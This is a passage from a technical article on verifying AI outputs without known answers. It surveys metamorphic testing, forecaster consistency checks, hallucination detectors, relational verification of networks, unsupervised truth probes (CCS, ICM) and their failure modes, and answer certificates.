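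Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1, and treated answers scoring above 0.8 as equivalent. In the questions about passages, 31 percent of false alarms arose because this model scored "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different. In the task about relations, 24 percent arose because two different answers were both correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

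Repeating a test doesn't reliably remove false alarms. The researchers reran 99,099 failed tests nine times and found that 28 percent failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they inspected, 21 percent of real faults failed every time, compared with 46 percent of false alarms caused by bad transformations. Rerunning a test doesn't fix a bad transformation, but a model that picks words partly at random may give a correct answer on another run.

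Several earlier studies of language software report similar false-alarm rates, up to 57 percent. False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to know whether an update made a system worse, and Terragni recommends tracking the failure rate over time. To show that a particular answer is false, someone still has to check that the reworded question has the same correct answer as the original.

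### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Chess has relations that are exact and easy to check. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It evaluates a position with a number from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change the correct evaluation. In a test of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6 percent of them and by more than 0.5 for 0.09 percent. When two evaluations differ by more than 0.5, at least one must be off by more than 0.25. In one game position, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68 percent to 0 after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

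Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of these errors by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst ones. An algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to make the evaluations disagree found up to nine times as many large differences. A low failure rate in a random sample is therefore weak evidence about every input in a region.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. Both models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the share of tests with a "strong" violation, one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

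| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals change in only one direction over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). The test took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 reached the 0.2 threshold, which makes the last row hard to compare with the others. Randomness didn't explain most of the inconsistency between paraphrases. When the researchers asked the same question four times without rewording it, the variation in answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

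Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its strong negation violations from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. But strong violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent for paraphrases and from 58.8 to 68.6 percent for Bayes' rule, so the instruction did not make the model more consistent in general.

To test legal judgments, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made the records better or worse, changing nothing else. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This check works even if people disagree about the right decision for any of these suspects, as long as they agree that an additional crime is never a reason to grant bail.

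They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. When they paraphrased the fact the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, so an early sign of accuracy would be useful. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether inconsistency between forecasts is such a sign. They checked forecasts against ten relations from probability theory and measured violations by treating the forecasts as betting prices. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The size of a violation is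 the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, this profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, V is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a failed check. If p is 0.89 and q is 0.01, p + q is also 0.1 away from 1, but V is about 0.057. V is more sensitive near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability makes a large difference to the odds.

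They applied the checks to forecasters built from eight language models, using 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. The outcomes were known, but were decided only after the models' training data ended. The researchers could therefore calculate each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation between inconsistency and Brier score means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

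| Relation | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten relations combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability relation predicted accuracy well on both sets, but the negation check correlated with it in the wrong direction on the news questions. Some of the correlation reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the combined figures. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical testing, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

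These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they can help someone choose a model but can't identify which of its forecasts are wrong. The sample was also small and excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50 percent. A forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Harsh Raj and others found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

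If inconsistency is only correlated with inaccuracy, making a model's answers more consistent may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The forecaster became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other relations reliably improved. The team also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, most of which nobody can score for accuracy yet.

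### Looking for false facts

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies, including several that use relations to detect false factual answers. One method, MetaRAG, splits an answer into individual claims, rewrites each, and checks the rewritten claims against documents the system retrieved. Another, Drowzee, derives its relations from stored facts. Other methods use no outside information.

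*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, one of these self-contained methods. MetaQA first asks a model for a short answer, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan." The model then writes several restatements and several negations of its answer. In separate queries, it judges whether each is true, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". If the original answer is true, the model should answer "yes" to the restatements and "no" to the negations. Departures from this pattern raise a score between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely the original answer is to be false.

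The baseline, SelfCheckGPT, repeats the original question and measures how well the new answers support the first one. It fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In the paper's example, a false answer about law scored 0.1 with SelfCheckGPT because the repeated answers mostly agreed with it. MetaQA scored the same answer 1.0 because the model did not confirm any of the rewritten statements as fact.

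Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, using three collections of factual questions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) with recall (the share of false answers that the method flags). MetaQA scored higher on every model, by 0.154 to 0.368. On Mistral-7B, its average F1 was 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT.

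MetaQA doubles the baseline's score, but its average F1 of 0.435 is still too low for a dependable detector. If its precision and recall were equal, more than half of the answers it flagged would be true, and it would miss more than half of the false ones. On HotpotQA, one of the three collections, Mistral-7B gave false answers 51 percent of the time, so flagging every answer there would give an F1 of about 0.68. That figure isn't directly comparable with MetaQA's average, which includes collections where errors may be rarer.

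Zheng and colleagues note that all such methods can miss an error if the model confidently repeats the same false claim in every variation. MetaQA also relies on the model under test to write and judge the variations, so a badly written negation can cause a false alarm.

### Proving a relation for every pair of inputs

All these experiments test a sample of pairs. To turn a relation into a guarantee for a region R, a verifier has to prove that

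for all x and x′ in R, if P(x, x′) holds, then Q(f(x), f(x′)) holds.

This statement compares two runs, so the query needs two copies of the network, as in the sine example. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) joins the copies into one larger network, called a product network. P becomes a condition on the combined input and Q a condition on the combined output, so a standard verifier can search for a pair of inputs that breaks the relation.

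Handling the copies separately can make the calculated bounds far too loose. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its input can be anywhere from −1 to 1 in each copy, but the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. Each output can then be anywhere from 0 to 1. A verifier that uses only these two output ranges can show only that the outputs differ by at most 1, although they never differ by more than 0.1.

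Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, track the differences between the copies directly. The property they verify is global robustness, which requires that

if no input value differs by more than ε, then the chosen output differs by at most δ,

for every pair of inputs in a whole region, and not just for inputs near one labelled example. An adaptive cruise control, for instance, should not react very differently to two similar traffic situations.

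Their tool, SABRE, calculates approximate bounds on the difference at each unit, layer by layer. In the example above, the basic approximation allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.05 even when the inputs are identical. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, SABRE splits the problem into one case where the difference at a chosen unit is positive and one where it is negative, which removes much of the slack at that unit. It then repeats the process on each case. SABRE's proofs are valid, but it may fail to prove a true property because the bounds remain approximate.

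The verified networks are small, and none is a language model. Fukuda and colleagues used 817 problems involving networks that classify digits, small photographs and traffic signs, as well as ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A standard ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Other researchers have compared more than two runs at once. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) verifies properties involving up to 50 runs of networks that classify handwritten digits and up to 25 runs of those that classify small photographs.

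A violation of global robustness can also reveal a false answer only if the correct answers are themselves globally robust. Correct answers about mayors aren't, since the right name can change from one day to the next. A better relation would use two templates, "Who was mayor of town t on date d?" and "On date d, who was the mayor of town t?" The specification would give both copies of the model the same town and date and require the same name from each. People would need to check only once that the two templates mean the same thing, and a proof would then cover every town and date, including those whose records burned. But a model could satisfy the specification by answering "Smith" to every question.

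## Theorems and experiments on recovering truth from consistency alone

Negations, combinations and implications relate answers to one another, as rewordings do. Enough of these relations together can nearly single out the true answers for some mathematical functions, but they can't do this for unrelated facts such as the names of mayors.

### Three facts and eight answer sheets

Let A, B and C be three unrelated statements, for example that Jones, Smith and Brown were each mayor of a different town on 1 May 1950. A system answers "yes" or "no" to each statement and to every logical combination of them, such as "not A" or "A and B". Its answer sheet is the full list of these answers. A sheet is consistent if its answers satisfy every law of logic. For example, "not A" must get the opposite answer to A, and "A and B" must get "yes" exactly when A and B both do.

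A consistent sheet can have any answers for A, B and C, and logic then determines the answer to every combination of them. Two choices for each of the three statements give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 consistent sheets.

| Sheet | A | B | C | Not A | A and B | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
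| 4 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

Each of these sheets describes a way things could have been, so none contains a contradiction, but only one describes what happened. If that is sheet 3, then sheet 6 is consistent even though it is wrong about all three towns. A check that uses every law of logic is therefore complete, because it accepts the true sheet, but not sound, because it also accepts the seven sheets with errors. For n unrelated statements, there are 2^n consistent sheets, and only one is true.

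Anchors reduce the number of possible sheets. An archive that confirms A rules out sheets 5 to 8. If it also shows that B is false, only sheets 3 and 4 remain, and a record about C determines which of the two is right. In general, anchoring k of the n statements leaves 2^(n−k) sheets.

A tester can sometimes save work by anchoring a combination of statements. A confirmed "yes" to "A and B and C" would settle all three at once, but a "no" would eliminate only sheet 1. No choice of questions is guaranteed to do better than one anchor per statement, because k yes-or-no questions have at most 2^k possible combinations of answers, and at least one of those combinations leaves 2^(n−k) or more sheets.

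Connections between the facts also help. If A and B named different people as mayor of the same town, they could not both be true, which would rule out sheets 1 and 2. But this requires knowing that the town had only one mayor at a time, which is a fact about the town, not a law of logic.

### Twenty anchors for a million answers

Relations can do nearly all the work when the answers have enough mathematical structure. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a well-known test for functions that take a string of n bits and return a single bit. To add two strings, add them position by position with the rule 1 + 1 = 0, so that 0110 + 0011 = 0101. A function f is linear if

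f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), for all strings x and y.

The values of a linear function f at the n strings with a single 1, such as 0100 and 0010, determine all its other values. Every other string is either all zeros, where f must be 0, or a sum of these strings. For example, f(0110) must equal f(0100) + f(0010).

With n = 20, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings. The table compares a linear function on these strings with the same number of unrelated facts.

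| | Linear function on 20 bits | 1,048,576 unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| All possible sets of answers | 2^1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 |
| Sets that satisfy the relations | 2^20 | 2^1,048,576 |
| Sets left after 20 anchors | 1 | 2^1,048,556 |

Checking the relation for every pair of strings would take about 550 billion comparisons. The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test instead picks x and y at random and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A linear function always passes. Moshkovitz and Minton (2010), in *Linearity Testing*, prove that if someone would have to change at least a share δ of f's values to make it linear, a single test fails with probability at least

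min(2/9, δ/2).

For example, if at least 2 percent of the values need changing, each test fails with probability at least 1 percent. The chance of passing 500 independent tests is then below 0.7 percent, and those tests look up only 1,500 values.

For each string y, the proof counts f(y) + f(x + y) as one vote on what the value at x should be, and it defines g(x) as the value with the most votes.

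1. Where f and g differ, at least half of the votes go against f(x), and each of those votes corresponds to a failed test. The probability of failure is therefore at least half the share of strings on which f and g differ.
2. If a test fails with probability below 2/9, a counting argument shows that more than two thirds of the votes at every string agree with g.
3. For any x and y, pick z at random. Each of the equations g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z), g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z) and g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z) then fails with probability below 1/3, so some z satisfies all three.
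4. Adding the first two equations cancels f(z) and gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). So g is linear, and step 1 limits how far f can be from it.

The test shows only that f is close to linear. If a single value out of a million is wrong, a test that looks up 1,500 values will almost certainly miss it, as Moshkovitz and Minton point out for any test with few queries. Such misses would be serious when every output has to be true, but lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe how to use linearity to correct the remaining errors. The method estimates the right value at any x0, even one where f is wrong, by picking a random x and computing f(x0 + x) + f(x). The strings x0 + x and x are each random on their own, so if a share δ of f's values is wrong, both values are right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ at 2 percent, one attempt is right at least 96 percent of the time, and the majority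 of eleven attempts is wrong less than twice in a million.

A program that returns 0 for every string passes every linearity test, so passing doesn't show that f is close to the intended function. The tester therefore also computes the corrected value at each of the twenty anchors, the strings with a single 1, and compares it with the known answer. If all twenty match, the corrected program computes the intended function on all 1,048,576 strings, apart from a small chance that the random tests led to a wrong conclusion.

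Other functions need even fewer known answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to test a program that computes remainders after division by R. One test checks that the remainders of two inputs add up to the remainder of their sum, and a second "neighbor" test checks that raising the input by 1 raises the remainder by 1. Both tests count R as 0. Together, the two relations identify the function without a table of known answers. Similar methods work for multiplying whole numbers, matrices and polynomials.

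The sums in "What is a + b?" have the same kind of structure. If a system's answers satisfy f(a, b) + f(c, d) = f(a + c, b + d) throughout the region, then its answers to 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 determine all million answers. The mayors have no such structure, because no operation combines two towns into a third whose mayor can be deduced from the mayors of the first two. Twenty archive records therefore establish only the twenty terms of office they cover.

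### Contrast-consistent search

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, may contain facts that its answers don't reflect, for instance when it repeats a common misconception. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find such facts without any correct answers to learn from. They reasoned that if a model represents knowledge, it probably does so as probabilities that obey the usual laws, and that few other features of the activations would obey them.

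CCS has four steps.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−).
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at one layer. Rescale the "Yes" group and the "No" group separately, which largely removes the difference caused by the last word.
3. Train a probe p, a simple formula that converts the activations for a text into a number between 0 and 1.
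4. Answer "yes" to the question if the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5.

Training adjusts the probe to minimise a loss, which for each question is

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from always returning 0.5. The loss is 0.0001 when p(x+) = 0.99 and p(x−) = 0.01, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

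Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss is not specific to knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for "yes" and h = 0 for "no". Consider a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h.

- The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
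- The second term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- The average in step 4 is [h + 1 − (1 − h)]/2 = h.

The loss is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

The second theorem in the paper is close to the argument about answer sheets. With a small correction that makes the loss's second term symmetrical, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of any one question flips the answer to that question but leaves the loss unchanged. For N questions, 2^N sets of answers therefore share the same loss. Even a probe that separates true from false perfectly might label them the wrong way round, so Burns and colleagues choose the labelling that scores above 50 percent on questions with known answers.

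These theorems don't show that training will find a useless probe. A linear formula can't express every feature h, and training favours features that stand out in the activations. Knowledge might stand out most, but the loss provides no reason to expect that.

### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the probes find in practice. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, processed film reviews, and the probe was supposed to determine whether each was positive. With ordinary prompts, CCS did well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in random starting values, had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 percent accuracy.

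Few real datasets contain such an obvious distraction, so another experiment used an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion of the review, again randomly positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this with Chinchilla, but it took several with a model trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

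In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's answer but described her as an opponent of capitalism who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. Those probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the consistency condition didn't identify them. That condition may contribute little even when CCS succeeds. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, has no consistency condition, yet it mostly made the same predictions as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation that PCA was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

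They expect more elaborate conditions to have the same weakness. Representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so a search for consistent features could find any of them.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, report much better results with a method that adds a second condition. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) takes a set of unlabelled statements and searches for "true" and "false" labels that don't contradict each other and that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

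α × (sum of log P(label | statement, all the other labelled statements)) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the model's probability for a label after it has read the other examples, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

An example in the paper pairs the statement that honesty is more harmless than lying with its reverse, and does the same for writing correct code and cheating on software tests. Logic requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 consistent sets of labels. The score is higher for sets in which the two pairs fit a single concept. In one such set, honesty and correct code are more harmless, and in another, lying and cheating are. The model assigns the first a higher probability because it matches what the model has learned about harmlessness. The choice among the four consistent sets therefore depends on the model's training.

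ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. ICM keeps the new labels if they improve the score. Otherwise, it keeps them with a probability that falls as the search continues, which helps it escape from poor early labels.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and measured accuracy on new examples. The tasks were to spot wrong answers that reflect common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

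| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The supplied labels are the correct answers, except for Alpaca, where each label is one person's preference and the test compares the model's answers with the majority vote of four people. The CCS figures are the best results across all layers and both directions. On the blog posts, people were right only 60 percent of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught.

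A control experiment suggests that ICM's labels reflect the model's own concepts. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. Models trained on ICM's labels did substantially better.

ICM fails when the desired concept isn't prominent in the model. In one experiment with pairs of poems, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

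### How much of the gain comes from consistency

Part of ICM's success probably comes from showing the model what the task is. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ICM on the same datasets with methods that use less compute. It first measured how much accuracy improves when a prompt includes many correctly labelled examples instead of none. Prompts with a few randomly labelled examples achieved 53 to 93 percent of this improvement. Random labels contain no information about truth, so these examples must have helped in another way. A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions between them achieved 83 to 100 percent.

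They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the correct answers. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". In practice, if two answers to a question have the same correct label, the rule requires them to get the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule gives them the same label. A model that marks London wrong because it is a capital can then label Saint Petersburg correctly without any information about that city. This leak may not explain most of the 90.9 percent result, because Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse accuracy on TruthfulQA without the rule, but the result is still not a clean measure of what a model can do without labels.

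Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct answers to check against, a user would not know when to stop the search. They also found that training on about 30,000 correct labels instead of about 2,000 improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, while their own unsupervised methods mostly failed to improve with more data. They did not test ICM with that much data.

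### Tests where truth has competition

In the datasets used for ICM, truth or quality is usually the most obvious difference between examples, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these features. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. ICM was too expensive to run, so they instead repeatedly fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples, a method that had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work.

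In the arithmetic test, each method had to choose between a right and a wrong solution from GSM8K. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense changed them by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it was more prominent in the model.

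They also used comments by politicians and others that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each comment had one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated label for political leaning. Every method mostly got political leaning right when the prompt asked about it. But when the prompt asked whether the comment was factually correct, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions combined many PCA probes, but this did not reliably help on other datasets.

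Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. On the mathematics problems, however, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, which surprised the researchers.

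To test questions without objective answers, one experiment mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to opinions. The measure of success was the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be close to 100 percent if all opinions got the same middling score and 50 percent if the two kinds of statement got the same spread of scores. Every unsupervised method scored below 60 percent, even though some separated correct from incorrect solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that the method that reuses its own predictions labelled all politically liberal answers as correct.

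The mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial, and some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the figures may not carry over to current models.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

The CCS loss requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1 and to be far from 0.5, which forces a definite answer even when the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examines this problem with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model cannot have learned whether this statement or its negation is true. The paper calls such statements "neither", meaning that the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation.

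Researchers tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Three existing types of probe, all trained to separate true statements from false ones, often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers added a statistical procedure that let the probes return "neither" when confidence was low.

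Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", which use every word instead of only the last. The combined probe was more accurate and worked better on subjects it had not been trained on. The directions found by the "true" and "false" probes were not exactly opposite, which they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of a single scale. This counts against the symmetry that CCS assumes, at least in models of this size and for simple statements. But the new probes were trained on labelled examples, so they don't show that the third category could have been found from consistency alone.

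For the questions about mayors, a probe that detects "neither" could help identify those where a model is likely to be guessing, but not those where it has learned a wrong name.

### When truth is the most prominent feature

If these methods find whatever feature a model represents most prominently, that would explain both their successes and their failures. The feature is often correctness in ordinary mathematics problems, but it may be the speaker's side in political comments. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM cannot bring out a concept that isn't prominent, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most prominent feature could be knowledge. They disagree mainly about how often it will be knowledge on questions that people can't answer.

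Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the most developed theoretical case for optimism in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that the missing supervision comes from what a model learned in pretraining. Their theorem covers learning from N correctly labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The score for a full set of answers is its accuracy on the labelled examples minus a penalty, which is larger for answers to which the pretrained model assigns lower probability. They prove that using the model that best approximates the source of the data gives the best worst-case lower bound on accuracy.

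This explains why a good pretrained model can choose well among many consistent sets of answers. But the penalty has N in its denominator, so the theorem gives no guarantee without labelled examples, and the paper offers a conjecture for that case. The theorem also measures accuracy as agreement with the process that generated the data. If that process reflects a mistake that most people make, the most coherent answers may include it.

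More relations of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, because a consistent person's false beliefs satisfy them too. Training examples in which the truth and the competing answer differ might remove it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that a probe fitted only where a model complies with its instructions cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, even when a linear formula could still recover the truth. Separating the two requires training cases in which someone knows that the prescribed answer is false.

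Researchers can detect when a probe has learned the wrong feature by comparing its answers with the correct ones on a benchmark. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use such a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm, since people would use these methods mainly on questions they have no other way to check.

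## Answers that come with a proof or certificate a program can check

Some questions are hard to answer, but a proposed answer is easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching. If a system answers "83 and 97", one multiplication shows that the answer is true, whether the system calculated the numbers or guessed them.

Computer scientists call this result checking. Blum and Kannan were among the first to study it, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A result checker is a program that accepts or rejects a single output of another program. Its verdict applies only to that input and output, so nobody has to analyse how the other program works. For the question about 8,051, multiplication is a sound and complete check because it accepts exactly the pairs whose product is 8,051.

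### Certificates

An answer that is hard to check by itself is often easy to check with a certificate, which is extra output that the program supplies for this purpose. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses sorting as an example. Suppose a program sorts 30, 10, 20 into 10, 20, 30. A checker can quickly confirm that the numbers never decrease, but an output of 10, 10, 10 would also pass that test. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which is about as much work as sorting them if it has no certificate. So the program also outputs the original position of each number, here 2, 3, 1. The checker confirms that each number appears at its stated position in the input and that no position is repeated, which takes one pass through the list.

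The article's checker is 14 lines long, has a formal proof of correctness, and works with any sorting program that supplies such a certificate. Proving a program itself correct can take far more effort. The article cites a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert work.

The certificate can come from an untrusted source, because the checker rejects it if it is wrong. But a correct answer can come with a wrong certificate, so a rejection doesn't prove that the answer is false.

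Opposite answers to the same question may need very different certificates. If a system says that 7917 is not prime, the factors 3 and 2639 prove it. To show that 7919 is prime, a system can use a method Vaughan Pratt published in 1975 and supply the number 7 with the factorisation 7918 = 2 × 37 × 107. The checker confirms that 7^7918 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7919, and that 7^3959, 7^214 and 7^74, whose exponents are 7918 divided by 2, 37 and 107, do not. It follows that the powers of 7 leave 7,918 different remainders, none sharing a factor with 7919. Those remainders are all the numbers from 1 to 7918, so 7919 is prime. The full certificate also has to show that 37 and 107 are prime. Trying every possible factor would be just as easy for a number this small, but Pratt's method also works for primes with hundreds of digits.

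Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, has a similar asymmetry. A formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)" is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. That choice is a certificate for the answer "yes". Many SAT solvers support the answer "no" with a logical proof that no choice works. Each step of the proof is easy to check, but the proof may have far more steps than the formula has symbols.

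### A filter that gives no false answers

A sound checker can turn any system into one that never gives a false answer. Suppose that for a question x, the system f outputs an answer y and a certificate c. Let V(x, y, c) be 1 if the checker accepts them and 0 otherwise. V is sound if V(x, y, c) = 1 implies T(x, y) = 1. Define a new system g by

g(x) = y if V(x, y, c) = 1, and "no answer" otherwise.

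For any input x in the region R, if V accepts, then T(x, g(x)) = 1 because V is sound. If V rejects or hasn't finished within a time limit, g outputs "no answer", which contains no false statement. So every answer g gives for an input in R is true.

This argument holds for any f, even one that has a trillion parameters, chooses words at random, or changes with every update, and R can be infinite. The proof for the road network covered two variables and took 15 hours of computation. Here someone only has to prove that V is sound, and V may be a few lines long.

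The cost is abstention. Suppose f answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right.

| | Checker accepts | Output becomes "no answer" |
|---|---|---|
| 700 right answers | 600 | 100 |
| 300 wrong answers | 0 | 300 |

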